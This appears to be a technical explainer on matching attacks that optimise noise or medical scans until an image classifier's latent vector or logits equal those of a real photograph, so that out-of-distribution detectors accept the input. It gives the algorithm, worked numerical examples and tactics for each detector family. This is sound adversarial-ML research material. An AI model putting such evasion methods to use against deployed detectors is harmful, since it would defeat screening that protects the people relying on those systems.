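# Matching attacks on out-of-distribution detectors: optimising noise until a classifier represents it as real data

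## What an out-of-distribution detector reads, and what it means to fool one

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the kinds of data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most work on it concerns image classifiers, which assign every picture to a class from a fixed list. A picture that belongs to one of those classes is an in-distribution (ID) sample. For a classifier of animals and household objects, a chest X-ray is an OOD input, and so is a square of random noise. An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags it as OOD when the score crosses a threshold. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a user's selfie. The classifier should reject the selfie or hand it to a person instead of naming a dish.

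Many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors work from numbers that the classifier computes on the way to its answer, rather than from the image itself. An attacker can exploit this by building a meaningless image that produces the same numbers as a real photograph. *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2020; revised January 2021) describes a general procedure that starts from noise or another plainly OOD image and adjusts the pixels until the classifier's internal features nearly equal those of a chosen in-distribution (ID) sample. Liang and colleagues call this an OOD attack, but "matching attack" is more exact because there are other ways to attack an OOD detector.

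### From pixels to probabilities

ResNet-18, one of the classifiers that Liang and colleagues attacked, is a convenient one to follow. It is an 18-layer neural network, and its standard version learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its input x is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. All the layers except the last together compress these into 512 numbers, the latent vector z = f(x). The last layer converts z into 1,000 logits, which are raw class scores. This layer is linear: in the formulation of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, it multiplies the latent vector by a matrix of weights W, with one row per class, and adds a list of offsets b. The logits are therefore l = Wz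 + b. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

p_c = exp(l_c) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

For a classifier with three classes, softmax turns logits of 5, 2 and 1 into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The probabilities of the known classes always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these", so the classifier needs a detector. An ImageNet classifier will give an X-ray an ImageNet label, possibly with high confidence. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, give the example of an unexpected and possibly allergenic object on a food-sorting line.

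A more accurate classifier does not always make a better out-of-distribution detector. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, that differed only in how they were trained on the same ImageNet data. Average detection performance improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original training recipe, and declined slightly above that.

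Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways an input can differ from the training data. In a semantic shift, the input shows something outside the list of classes. In a covariate shift, the class is familiar but its appearance is new, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives a sketch of a dog. OOD detection mostly concerns semantic shift, since a good classifier should still recognise the sketched dog. Random noise differs from photographs in both ways, so it seems like it should be easy to detect.

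### The scores

Engineers add a post-hoc detector to a trained classifier without retraining it, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't change. Many of these detectors need no examples of OOD data, which nobody can list in advance. Liang and colleagues write the score as d(z), a second function applied to the latent vector z. The table lists the main families of detectors, including two that work directly on the input. Signs are chosen so that a higher score always means a more ID-like input.

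| What the detector uses | Score | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | max_c p_c | Maximum softmax probability |
| Logits | log Σ_c exp(l_c) | Energy score |
| Latent vector | −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_c) | Mahalanobis distance |
| Latent vector | −(distance from z to the k-th closest training vector) | Nearest neighbours |
| Several layers | Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x) | Layer-wise Mahalanobis |
| The input | log p(x) | Density model |
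| The input | −‖x − x̂‖ | Reconstruction error |

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline in 2017. It is the classifier's confidence in its top class, 0.936 in the three-class example. ODIN refines this by dividing the logits by a constant and slightly altering the image before taking the maximum. *SABRE* (2026), a study of how to choose among detectors, describes the energy score as replacing the maximum probability with the log-sum-exp of the logits. The log-sum-exp reflects the logits' overall level, which softmax discards. Subtracting 3 from each logit in the example leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the log-sum-exp from 5.07 to 2.07. An input with weak logits for every class can therefore have high confidence but a poor energy score.

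*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) returned to comparing latent vectors. Its detector stores the mean latent vector μ_c of each class and a shared covariance matrix C, which describes how the training vectors spread around their class means. It measures the squared distance from z to the nearest class mean, scaled by that spread. A small deviation in a direction where the training vectors hardly vary can add as much to this distance as a large one in a direction where they vary widely. Nearest-neighbour detectors compare z with the stored training vectors directly, without assuming a shape for the classes.

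Lee and colleagues also computed the Mahalanobis score M_ℓ at several depths ℓ of the network and summed the scores with weights α_ℓ fitted on validation images. They tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, on photographs of house numbers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID samples, the detector detected 54.5% of the house numbers using only the final features and 91.5% using several layers. Another family of detectors also uses layers throughout the network, but computes Gram matrices, which record how the feature channels within a layer vary together.

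Density models and autoencoders do not depend on the classifier. A density model estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution. Glow, the density model Liang and colleagues studied, has an internal representation with as many dimensions as the image, so it does not compress the image. An autoencoder compresses the image and rebuilds it as x̂, and a poor reconstruction marks the input as OOD. Both approaches have weaknesses even without an attack. Liang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a density model's likelihoods may fail to separate OOD images from training images. They add that an autoencoder may rebuild unfamiliar images well, and that a CT scan of a heart and a slightly deformed version can differ greatly pixel by pixel.

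Newer methods mostly rework these families. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers. Five of the detectors use the classifier's output, ten use features, four trim activations or weights before applying an energy-like score, and two combine features with logits. Recent variants of the Mahalanobis score, which first scale every latent vector to the same length, did best on six of the eight classifiers.

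They are not the best choice everywhere. Krumpl and colleagues also tested 21 detectors and found none that suited all 56 of their models. In the experiments of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, logit scores did best on convolutional networks when the OOD images resembled the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the latent space became more competitive as the resemblance decreased. On vision transformers, a different network design, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly a simple model of the training features reconstructs z. An attacker can therefore hardly guess which detector a given system uses. But Gursoy and Mansard (2026) observe in *TriScore* that a post-hoc detector usually relies on a single signal from the classifier, and that an adversarial change to the input can preserve this signal.

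### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers compare detectors mainly by two figures, both of which can be computed from a small invented example. Suppose a detector scores 20 ID samples and four OOD inputs. One ID sample scores 0.40, four score 0.60 and fifteen score 0.90. The OOD inputs score 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID samples. Here a threshold of 0.60 accepts 19 of the 20 ID samples and one of the four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 25%. FPR stands for "false positive rate". ID is by convention the positive class, so an accepted OOD input is a false positive. Real figures can be much higher. On a benchmark that Rozumnyi and colleagues built from mislabelled pictures in ImageNet's validation set, the lowest FPR95 among their eight ImageNet classifiers was 64.4%.

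AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores. It equals the probability that a random ID sample scores higher than a random OOD input. The example has 80 such pairs. The ID sample at 0.40 scores higher in two of its four pairs, the four at 0.60 in three each, and the fifteen at 0.90 in all four each, so the AUROC is 74/80 = 0.925.

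An AUROC of 0.5 means that the score separates OOD from ID inputs no better than a coin toss. AUROC is also 0.5 when every OOD input has exactly the same score as an ID partner, since a tie counts as half a win. A perfect matching attack would therefore bring AUROC down to 0.5 but not below it.

AUROC values well below 0.5 mean that the order has reversed and the OOD inputs look more ID-like than the real samples. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested images altered to cause misclassification. As the permitted alteration grew, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell to 0.370, then 0.105, then 0.023, because the attack made the classifier very confident in the wrong class. A reversed order still carries information, since flipping the score's sign would raise the AUROC above 0.5, whereas an AUROC of exactly 0.5 would not change. Liang and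 colleagues considered flipping the sign for a detector with an AUROC of 0.203 under their attack. This would have raised the figure to 0.797, but it would have ruined the same detector on ordinary OOD images.

### Attacks on classifiers and attacks on detectors

An adversarial example usually means a real image with a small change that alters the class the classifier assigns to it. For example, a picture of a panda still looks like a panda to any viewer, but the classifier assigns it another class. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard form, in which the attacker looks for a change δ that maximises the classifier's error on x + δ while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε. The attacker does not need to consider the detector.

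Other attackers target the detector. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes an attacker who takes a natural OOD image x, such as a photograph of a texture, and looks for a small perturbation δ that makes the detector's score S(x + δ) as high as possible, so that the detector accepts the image as ID. Lowering the score of an ID sample in the same way produces a false alarm.

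A matching attack also begins with an OOD image, often noise, but it copies a particular real sample instead of driving a score upward. In its basic form it minimises ‖f(x_out) − f(x_in)‖², the squared distance between the latent vectors of the attacked image and the target sample. Any detector that computes its score from z alone then receives nearly the same input for both. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is used or what its threshold is, whereas an image that maximises one detector's score may still fail against another. But if the detector would reject the target sample, it will probably reject the copy too. Nearly equal vectors can also get different scores where d changes steeply, as the Mahalanobis score can in directions where the training vectors hardly vary.

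Liang and colleagues say that adversarial examples and their own attack are "completely different things". The aims do differ, but the optimisation is much the same. Both methods limit how far the image can change, but an adversarial example does so to keep the picture recognisable, while a matching attack does so to keep it close to the starting image, and so unlike any real sample.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied a case between the two. He altered real images so heavily that a person would no longer recognise them, while the classifier kept its original, correct prediction. Detectors based on confidence or energy detected none of these images. A Mahalanobis detector detected all of them, although an attacker could evade it too. Keeping a prediction is easier than copying a latent vector z, and it leaves traces in z that a feature-based detector can find.

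### Measuring the change, and what the attacker knows

The budget limits the size of δ, which is commonly measured by one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary length of δ as a vector. When colour values run from 0 to 1, a typical L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.03.

Changing each of ResNet-18's 150,528 input values by that amount produces a faint haze over the picture, with an L2 norm of about 12.2. An L2 budget of 12.2 would also allow an attacker to switch 148 values from fully dark to fully bright, which would exceed the L∞ budget. The same haze on a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, has an L2 norm of only 1.7, so an L2 budget means little without knowing the image size.

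These attacks usually assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights. The attacker can then compute gradients, which measure how fast a chosen quantity inside the network changes as each colour value in the image changes. A matching attack uses the gradient of the distance between the two latent vectors to reduce that distance. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and Lorenz and colleagues treat this attacker as strictly weaker. White-box access is a realistic assumption for a classifier like ResNet-18, whose trained weights anyone can download, but a worst case for a private system.

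An attacker may know the classifier without knowing the detector, but an adaptive attack uses full knowledge of both. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* treats a detector's success against an attack that doesn't account for it as weak evidence of robustness.

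## The matching procedure, step by step

A matching attack changes only the pixels of one image and keeps the classifier's weights fixed. Liang and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 1. It takes a target sample x_in, a starting image x′_out, the part f of the classifier that computes the latent vector, a budget ε, a step count N and a step size α. It returns an image x_out whose latent vector f(x_out) nearly equals f(x_in).

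### Algorithm 1

1. Draw random noise ξ with a norm of at most ε.
2. Add the noise to the starting image: x_out = x′_out + ξ.
3. Define the loss J(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x_in)‖², the squared distance between the two latent vectors.
4. Repeat N times: x_out ← clip(x_out − α · h(J′(x_out))).

Here J′ is the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, h rescales that gradient, and clip brings the image back into the allowed region.

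The attacker chooses both the starting image and the target image. For the ImageNet classifiers, Liang and colleagues wanted starting images that clearly belonged to none of the 1,000 classes. Those classes cover a great variety of natural and artificial objects, so they used a chest X-ray, a CT scan of a lung and random noise. The same starting image can be used with any number of targets. The researchers paired each of the three with the same 1,000 photographs and produced a separate image for every pair.

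The loss J is zero when the two latent vectors are equal. It contains no class label, but the classifier's last layer takes only z as input, so the classifier normally gives the optimised input the target's label when their latent vectors match closely. The function f can also return another output, such as the logits or a detector's score, without changing the rest of the algorithm.

By the chain rule, the gradient is

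J′(x) = 2 (∂f/∂x)ᵀ (f(x) − f(x_in))

The matrix ∂f/∂x gives how strongly each latent entry responds to each pixel value. For ResNet-18 it has 512 rows and 150,528 columns, but the attack doesn't need to construct it explicitly, because backpropagation computes the whole product with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Training also uses backpropagation to compute gradients, but the attack adjusts the pixels instead of the weights, which stay fixed.

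Liang and colleagues assume only that f is sub-differentiable. This allows kinks like the one in the ReLU, a very common network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. They also treat any preprocessing of the image as the first layer of f, so the budget and the pixel limits apply to the image itself, not to a rescaled copy.

The clip first computes the total change δ = x_out − x′_out. Under an L2 budget, if δ is longer than ε, the clip multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖, which moves the image straight back to the edge of the allowed ball. Under an L∞ budget, it limits each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. Under either budget, it then sets any colour value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. This cannot break the budget, because the starting image has valid values and each correction moves a value closer to its starting value. The ball is centred on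 the original starting image rather than the noisy version from step 2, so the initial noise counts towards the budget.

Without the clip, the algorithm could return the target itself, since J(x_in) = 0. A budget smaller than the distance between the two images prevents this. Liang and colleagues call the clip "very important" for this reason, but claim only that its output "may be OOD". An image can be close to noise in L2 distance and still show a faint object.

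Algorithm 1 is a variant of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to make adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the PGD update as

x ← Π(x + α · sgn(∇L))

where L is the classifier's error on the correct label and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. PGD moves uphill on the classification error. Algorithm 1 moves downhill on the latent distance.

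Step 1 uses random noise because gradient steps can get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change makes the match worse although a better match exists elsewhere. Liang and colleagues suggest repeating the algorithm from new noise and keeping the best result. The gain may be small for ordinary adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The runs ended at many widely separated points, but the final losses were all similar. Restarts matter more for classifiers trained to resist attacks, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Both results concern misclassification. Minimising a latent distance could behave differently, since it requires bringing hundreds of numbers to set values at once.

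### A four-pixel example

In a small example, an image has four pixels and the encoder adds them in pairs, giving z = (x1 + x2, x3 + x4). The target sample is (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2), a row of alternating bright and dark pixels, with z = (1, 1). The starting image is (0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5), with z = (0.6, 1.2). The latent vectors are √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.447 apart, so J = 0.2. The example leaves out the initial noise.

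This case is simple enough to solve by hand. The first pair of pixels has to gain 0.4 in total and the second pair has to lose 0.2. The shortest correction splits each amount equally between the two pixels. It is (0.2, 0.2, −0.1, −0.1), and its length is √0.1 = 0.316. The corrected image is (0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4), and its latent vector is exactly (1, 1). The image is still 0.76 from the target, only slightly closer than the starting image, which was 0.82 away. It lacks the target's bright and dark stripes, but a detector that uses only z cannot distinguish it from the target.

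Algorithm 1 approaches the same solution by gradient steps. The derivative of J for each pixel is twice the error of its pair, so the initial gradient is (−0.8, −0.8, 0.4, 0.4), and its length is 1.265. Under an L2 budget, h divides the gradient by its length, giving (−0.632, −0.632, 0.316, 0.316). A step with α = 0.1 subtracts a tenth of this vector from the image. With a budget too large to limit the steps, the first four are as follows.

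| Step | Image | z | Latent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.200, 0.400, 0.700, 0.500) | (0.600, 1.200) | 0.447 |
| 1 | (0.263, 0.463, 0.668, 0.468) | (0.726, 1.137) | 0.306 |
| 2 | (0.326, 0.526, 0.637, 0.437) | (0.853, 1.074) | 0.164 |
| 3 | (0.390, 0.590, 0.605, 0.405) | (0.979, 1.010) | 0.023 |
| 4 | (0.453, 0.653, 0.574, 0.374) | (1.106, 0.947) | 0.118 |

The third step nearly reaches the solution and the fourth overshoots it, because a normalised step is 0.1 long however small the remaining error is. Further steps would alternate between the images in rows 3 and 4, so the attacker has to shorten the steps to get closer.

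Suppose instead that ε = 0.2. The first two steps are the same and bring the image exactly to the edge of the ball. The third step moves it 0.3 from the starting image, so the clip multiplies the change by 0.2/0.3 and returns the image to its position in row 2. Every later step ends in the same place, with a latent error of about 0.16. Taking more steps or shorter ones cannot reduce this error. For any budget ε up to 0.316, the smallest achievable error is √2 × (0.316 − ε), which falls linearly as the budget grows and reaches zero at 0.316.

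Restarts would not reduce this error either, because the encoder is linear and so J has no poor local minima. But when the budget allows an exact match, the initial noise affects which match the attack finds. If the noise were (0.05, −0.05, 0, 0), the shortest correction would lead to (0.45, 0.55, 0.6, 0.4), which also has z = (1, 1).

### The direction and length of a step

The function h depends on the norm because the direction of steepest descent depends on how the size of a step is measured. A small change v alters the loss by approximately g · v, where g is the gradient. Among all changes with an L2 length of α, the one that lowers the loss most is −αg/‖g‖₂, the normalised step used in the example. Under the L∞ norm, the best step is −α · sign(g), which moves every pixel by the full α in whichever direction lowers the loss. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) describes sign descent as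 steepest descent under the L∞ norm. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a single PGD formula for all norms, in which only the steepest direction and the projection depend on the norm.

In the four-pixel example, a sign step with α = 0.1 gives (0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4), with z = (0.8, 1.0). The second pair now matches, so its gradient is zero. The next step moves only the first pair and reaches an exact match at (0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4). No pixel has moved by more than 0.2, so the match is within an L∞ budget of 0.2, though not within an L2 budget of 0.2.

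Liang and colleagues used the L2 norm in all their experiments and set α to ε/100. They could use a fixed fraction because the gradient is normalised. The length of a raw gradient depends on the network, the image and the remaining error, so a step size that suits one pair of images could be far too long or too short for another.

Their code did not apply the update exactly as Algorithm 1 states it, however. It used Adamax, an optimiser that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014) for training networks. At step t, Adamax does the following separately for each pixel value:

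m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

u ← max(β₂u, |g|)

x ← x − (α / (1 − β₁ᵗ)) · m/u

Here m is a running average of recent gradients, and u is the largest gradient magnitude so far, with older values shrunk slightly at each step. The default values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The factor 1 − β₁ᵗ corrects for m starting at zero. On the first step, m divided by this factor is g, and u is |g|, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by α. Adamax's first step is therefore a sign step, even when the budget uses the L2 norm.

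In later steps, when a pixel overshoots and its gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values largely cancel in m, so the steps become shorter. This counteracts the oscillation between rows 3 and 4 of the example. Averaging also keeps the image moving past small irregularities in the loss.

Adamax also changes the meaning of α, which Liang and colleagues define as the optimiser's learning rate. If each of the 150,528 values in a ResNet-18 input moves by ε/100, the first step has an L2 length of √150,528 × ε/100, or about 3.9ε, which the clip would scale back to ε. A normalised step of the same nominal size would be only 0.01ε long, so it would take at least 100 steps to get from the starting image to the edge of the ball. The final image stays within the budget either way, but anyone who reimplements the attack from the printed update alone will get a slower search.

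### The recipe for model metamers

Neuroscientists use nearly the same procedure for a different purpose. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for artificial networks. Their model metamers are inputs made from noise that give the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural image or sound. They wanted to know whether people would recognise these inputs, as people should if the network ignores the same differences they do.

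For images, Feather and colleagues drew each starting value from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the starting image looks like grey static. Starting from white noise avoids favouring any class of object. Liang and colleagues also started from noise, but their procedure allows any starting image outside the training classes.

The loss is ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A contains the natural image's activations at the chosen layer and A′ contains the metamer's. Dividing by ‖A‖ makes the error a proportion, so 0.01 means 1% whether the layer's activations are large or small. This matters because Feather and colleagues compared many layers of many networks. Dividing the distance by a constant or squaring it does not change the direction of steepest descent, so the normalised L2 step of Algorithm 1 would be identical under either loss.

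The optimisation runs for 24,000 steps. Each step can have an L2 length of at most 1 at first, and this limit halves after every 3,000 steps, reaching 1/128 for the last 3,000. Long steps cover the distance from noise quickly, and short ones allow a precise match at the end. The same schedule would fix the overshooting in the four-pixel example. With α fixed at 0.1, the latent error can remain as large as 0.14, but halving α seven times would reduce it to about 0.001.

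The recipe has no ε-ball around the starting noise. Its limit on single steps hardly restricts the total distance, since the 24,000 steps could add up to almost 6,000, and two images of 224 by 224 pixels are at most 388 apart. An attacker needs the ball to keep the result away from real images, but Feather and colleagues were testing whether the network and people share the same invariances. A result that resembled the original would have been a sign that they do, and a ball around the noise would have biased the test against that outcome.

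Feather and colleagues had to change one derivative. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, and its derivative there is also zero. Suppose the first latent entry in the four-pixel example were max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.7). The target would give 0.3 and the starting image 0, but the gradient for the first two pixels would be zero, so they would never move. Feather and colleagues found that noise produced many such zeros, which made layers directly after a ReLU hard to match. They therefore set the derivative to 1 everywhere for the ReLU at the matched layer and left the other ReLUs unchanged. This changes the direction of the search but not the network's outputs. Algorithm 1 doesn't include this change, so it depends on the initial noise, or on changes made to match other latent entries, to make a unit's output positive.

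Algorithm 1 stops after N steps, whatever the error, whereas Feather and colleagues checked each metamer after optimisation. They discarded it if its activations were not clearly closer to the original's than those of two random training examples were to each other, or if the network assigned it a different class from the original. These checks prevented them from mistaking a failed optimisation for a property of the network.

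Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, rewrote the recipe as PGD, which formally unifies the two procedures. Their ε is 10,000, far more than the distance between any two valid images, so the projection has no effect. They take 40,000 steps, with a step size that falls from 1.0 to 0.005. When they match several networks together, they switch to the next network every ten steps, which favours images that all the networks treat like the original. An attacker facing an unknown classifier might try the same thing, although Lukas and colleagues did not test detectors.

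Borji requires each of his heavily altered real images to end up at least a set L2 distance from the original, so his budget is a minimum instead of a maximum. To evade a Mahalanobis detector, he adds the Mahalanobis distance to the loss, which pulls the latent vector back towards the training data of the original class. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the detection rate to zero. Liang and colleagues keep the image near something that is not real data. Borji's minimum distance is a looser rule, because an image can be far from one photograph of a dog and still be a good picture of another dog.

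### Where the method came from

Several years before the matching attack, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced meaningless images that a classifier accepts with high confidence, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates a population of images and keeps those that raise the confidence for some class. Starting from random pixels, they needed fewer than 50 generations to make a digit classifier at least 99.99% confident in images that looked like static. An ImageNet classifier was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. With an encoding that produces regular patterns instead of static, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

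These fooling images have no target sample. The search raises one output and leaves the rest of the latent vector unconstrained, so a detector that compares latent vectors may still reject them.

The loss in Algorithm 1 comes from *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014), which used it to study how much of an image survives in a network's internal representation. They started with random noise and used gradient descent with momentum to minimise the squared distance between its representation and that of a real image. From the 1,000 numbers that a network computes just before softmax, they obtained five different reconstructions of one image, all practically equivalent for the network.

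Their loss also includes a natural-image prior, which penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. This steers the search towards images that look like photographs, and many later inversion methods use something similar. *Hypersolid* (2026), for example, enlarges the image in stages from 28 by 28 pixels to 224 by 224, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and applies random shifts and regular blurring. It also minimises the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. That would be a poor choice for an attack, because a vector with the right direction but the wrong length gives different logits and a different energy score.

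A matching attack omits the prior because its result should not look natural, and because matching is easier without it. Feather and colleagues generally got worse matches when they added Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties to their own procedure. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers for the first layer of one network met their criteria. *Readout Representation* (2025) still uses the plain update without any prior, applying it to random pixels as a check on a method that normally generates its images with a second network.

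Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, came closest to Algorithm 1. They minimised the same squared distance between an altered image and a target, and also limited the change. But they started from a real photograph and wanted the change to be invisible, so they let each colour value move by no more than about 10 out of 255. Their optimiser, L-BFGS-B, accepts upper and lower limits for each pixel, so it needs no separate clip. In a test with 100 random pairs of ImageNet images, the network gave the altered image the target's class in 95 cases, although the loss did not use class labels. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses a similar loss and allows any vector as the target, including one that does not come from any image.

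Liang and colleagues could therefore reuse an existing optimisation method in 2020. They kept its loss and its limit on how much the input could change, but started from noise or a medical scan instead of a photograph, and applied the method to detectors meant to reject such inputs.

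## Choosing what to match: latent vector, logits, several layers or the detector's score

Algorithm 1 works with any differentiable output in place of f, so the attacker has to choose which output to match. This choice determines which detectors the attack defeats and how hard the optimisation is.

### The coverage rule

Let q(x) be the matched quantity, such as the latent vector or the logits. Suppose a detector computes its score from q alone, so that S(x) = d(q(x)) for some function d. If q(x_out) = q(x_in), then

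S(x_out) = d(q(x_out)) = d(q(x_in)) = S(x_in)

The proof assumes nothing about the detector d, so it also holds for detectors the attacker doesn't know about. Liang and colleagues make this argument for the latent vector z. A latent match defeats nearest-neighbour and final-layer Mahalanobis detectors, which use z directly. It also defeats softmax and energy scores, because they are computed from the logits, which are a function of z. A logit match defeats only scores computed from the logits, and a score match is guaranteed to defeat only the detector that uses that score.

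The rule also applies to detectors invented later. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduced LogitGap, a score that averages the differences between the largest logit and each of the others. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give a score of (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. An attacker who had matched a photograph's logits in 2021 would also have matched its LogitGap score.

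Two inputs can have the same logits but different latent vectors. For example, a classifier with three latent entries and two classes might have logits (z1 + z3, z2 + z3). The latent vectors (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) then both give logits of (2, 1), so both inputs have a softmax confidence of 73.1% and an energy score of 2.31. But the vectors are √3 = 1.73 apart. If the training vectors cluster tightly around (2, 1, 0), a nearest-neighbour detector will accept the first input and flag the second.

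This gap is large for a CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, which maps 512 latent entries to 10 logits. The ImageNet version maps them to 1,000 logits. If the columns of its final layer's weight matrix are linearly independent, the logits determine z, so an exact logit match is also a latent match.

The rule fails if the detector uses anything besides q. ODIN alters the image slightly before computing the logits, so Liang and colleagues matched the logits of the altered image. They also matched the logits of JEM, a classifier that is also a density model. One of JEM's scores is the size of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the pixels. Two images can have the same logits but gradients of different sizes, so matching the logits does not determine this score. The AUROC of the detector using this score fell to 0.203 under the attack.

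An attack on one detector's score can also defeat other detectors. Gursoy and Mansard optimised images to be misclassified and to evade their detector, TriScore. At the best setting, 86% to 99% of the images did both, depending on the classifier. The same images evaded five other detectors at least 99% of the time, including the maximum softmax probability and the energy score. These scores all depend on the classifier's output, so an image that improves one will probably improve the others. The attack may not transfer to feature-based detectors, such as the Mahalanobis detector that flagged all of Borji's images.

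### The price of coverage

Each number to be matched is another condition on the same pixels.

| Quantity matched | Numbers to match | Scores covered |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's score | 1 | That detector's score |
| Logits | 10 for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for ImageNet | Every score of the logits |
| Latent vector | 512 in ResNet-18 | Every score of z, including scores of the logits |
| Channel averages at several layers | 64 to 512 per layer in ResNet-18 | Every score of those averages |
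| Full feature maps | Up to 802,816 for one layer in ResNet-18 | Every score of those maps |

The largest figure is for the first convolutional layer of ResNet-18, which produces 64 channels of 112 by 112 values. That is more than five times the number of colour values in the image, so few images other than the target could match it exactly. But detectors rarely use full maps. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector averages each channel to a single number, so an attack has only 64 values to match in this layer. Liang and colleagues conclude that this averaging makes the detector breakable even though it uses several layers.

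Liang and colleagues also applied this approach to a Deep Ensemble, a detector that averages the probabilities of several networks. They joined the logits of six CIFAR-10 networks into one 60-number vector and matched it. Matching the ten averaged probabilities would have been enough for this detector, but matching all 60 logits also matches scores that measure how much the networks disagree.

### When a near match is not enough

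The coverage rule requires an exact match, but gradient descent only reaches an approximate one. The remaining error matters most for scores that can change sharply with a small change in their input, such as the Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose the target's latent vector is exactly at its class mean and the attack misses it by 0.05 in one direction. If the training vectors have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, the error adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If their standard deviation is 0.001, it adds 50² = 2,500. Training vectors have an average squared distance of about 512 from their own class means in 512 dimensions, so the detector would flag the image in the second case, even though the error has the same Euclidean length in both. An attacker who knows the covariance matrix can avoid this by using it to scale the latent error in the same way.

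Liang and colleagues attacked the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector in two ways. Matching its score brought the AUROC to 0.500 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Matching the joined features gave 0.467 and 0.604 respectively, so some difference remained.

Matching features gave AUROC values further from 0.5, at 0.179 and 0.377, when the detector preprocessed each image before scoring it. The attack had matched the features of the unprocessed image, and the detector no longer used those features. Liang and colleagues attribute the shift to the preprocessing, which left the noise images with smaller distances than the real ones. The detector would therefore still accept most of the noise images, but an observer could tell the two groups apart by their distances.

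### Repairing an unstable gradient

Matching a score directly requires a usable gradient, and the Gram-matrix detector does not provide one. For each layer it computes

G = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

where F contains the layer's features, with one row per channel, and the powers apply to each entry separately. Liang and colleagues got infinite or undefined gradients from this formula.

Zeros are a likely cause. If B is an entry of the product inside the brackets, the derivative of B^(1/p) is infinite at B = 0 for any p above 1. The derivative of B with respect to a feature that equals zero is zero. Backpropagation multiplies the two, and infinity times zero is undefined. ReLU layers produce many zeros, and one undefined value is enough to make the gradient unusable.

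The repair was to compute in 64-bit precision and replace B^(1/p) with

exp((1/p) · log(B + 10⁻⁴⁰))

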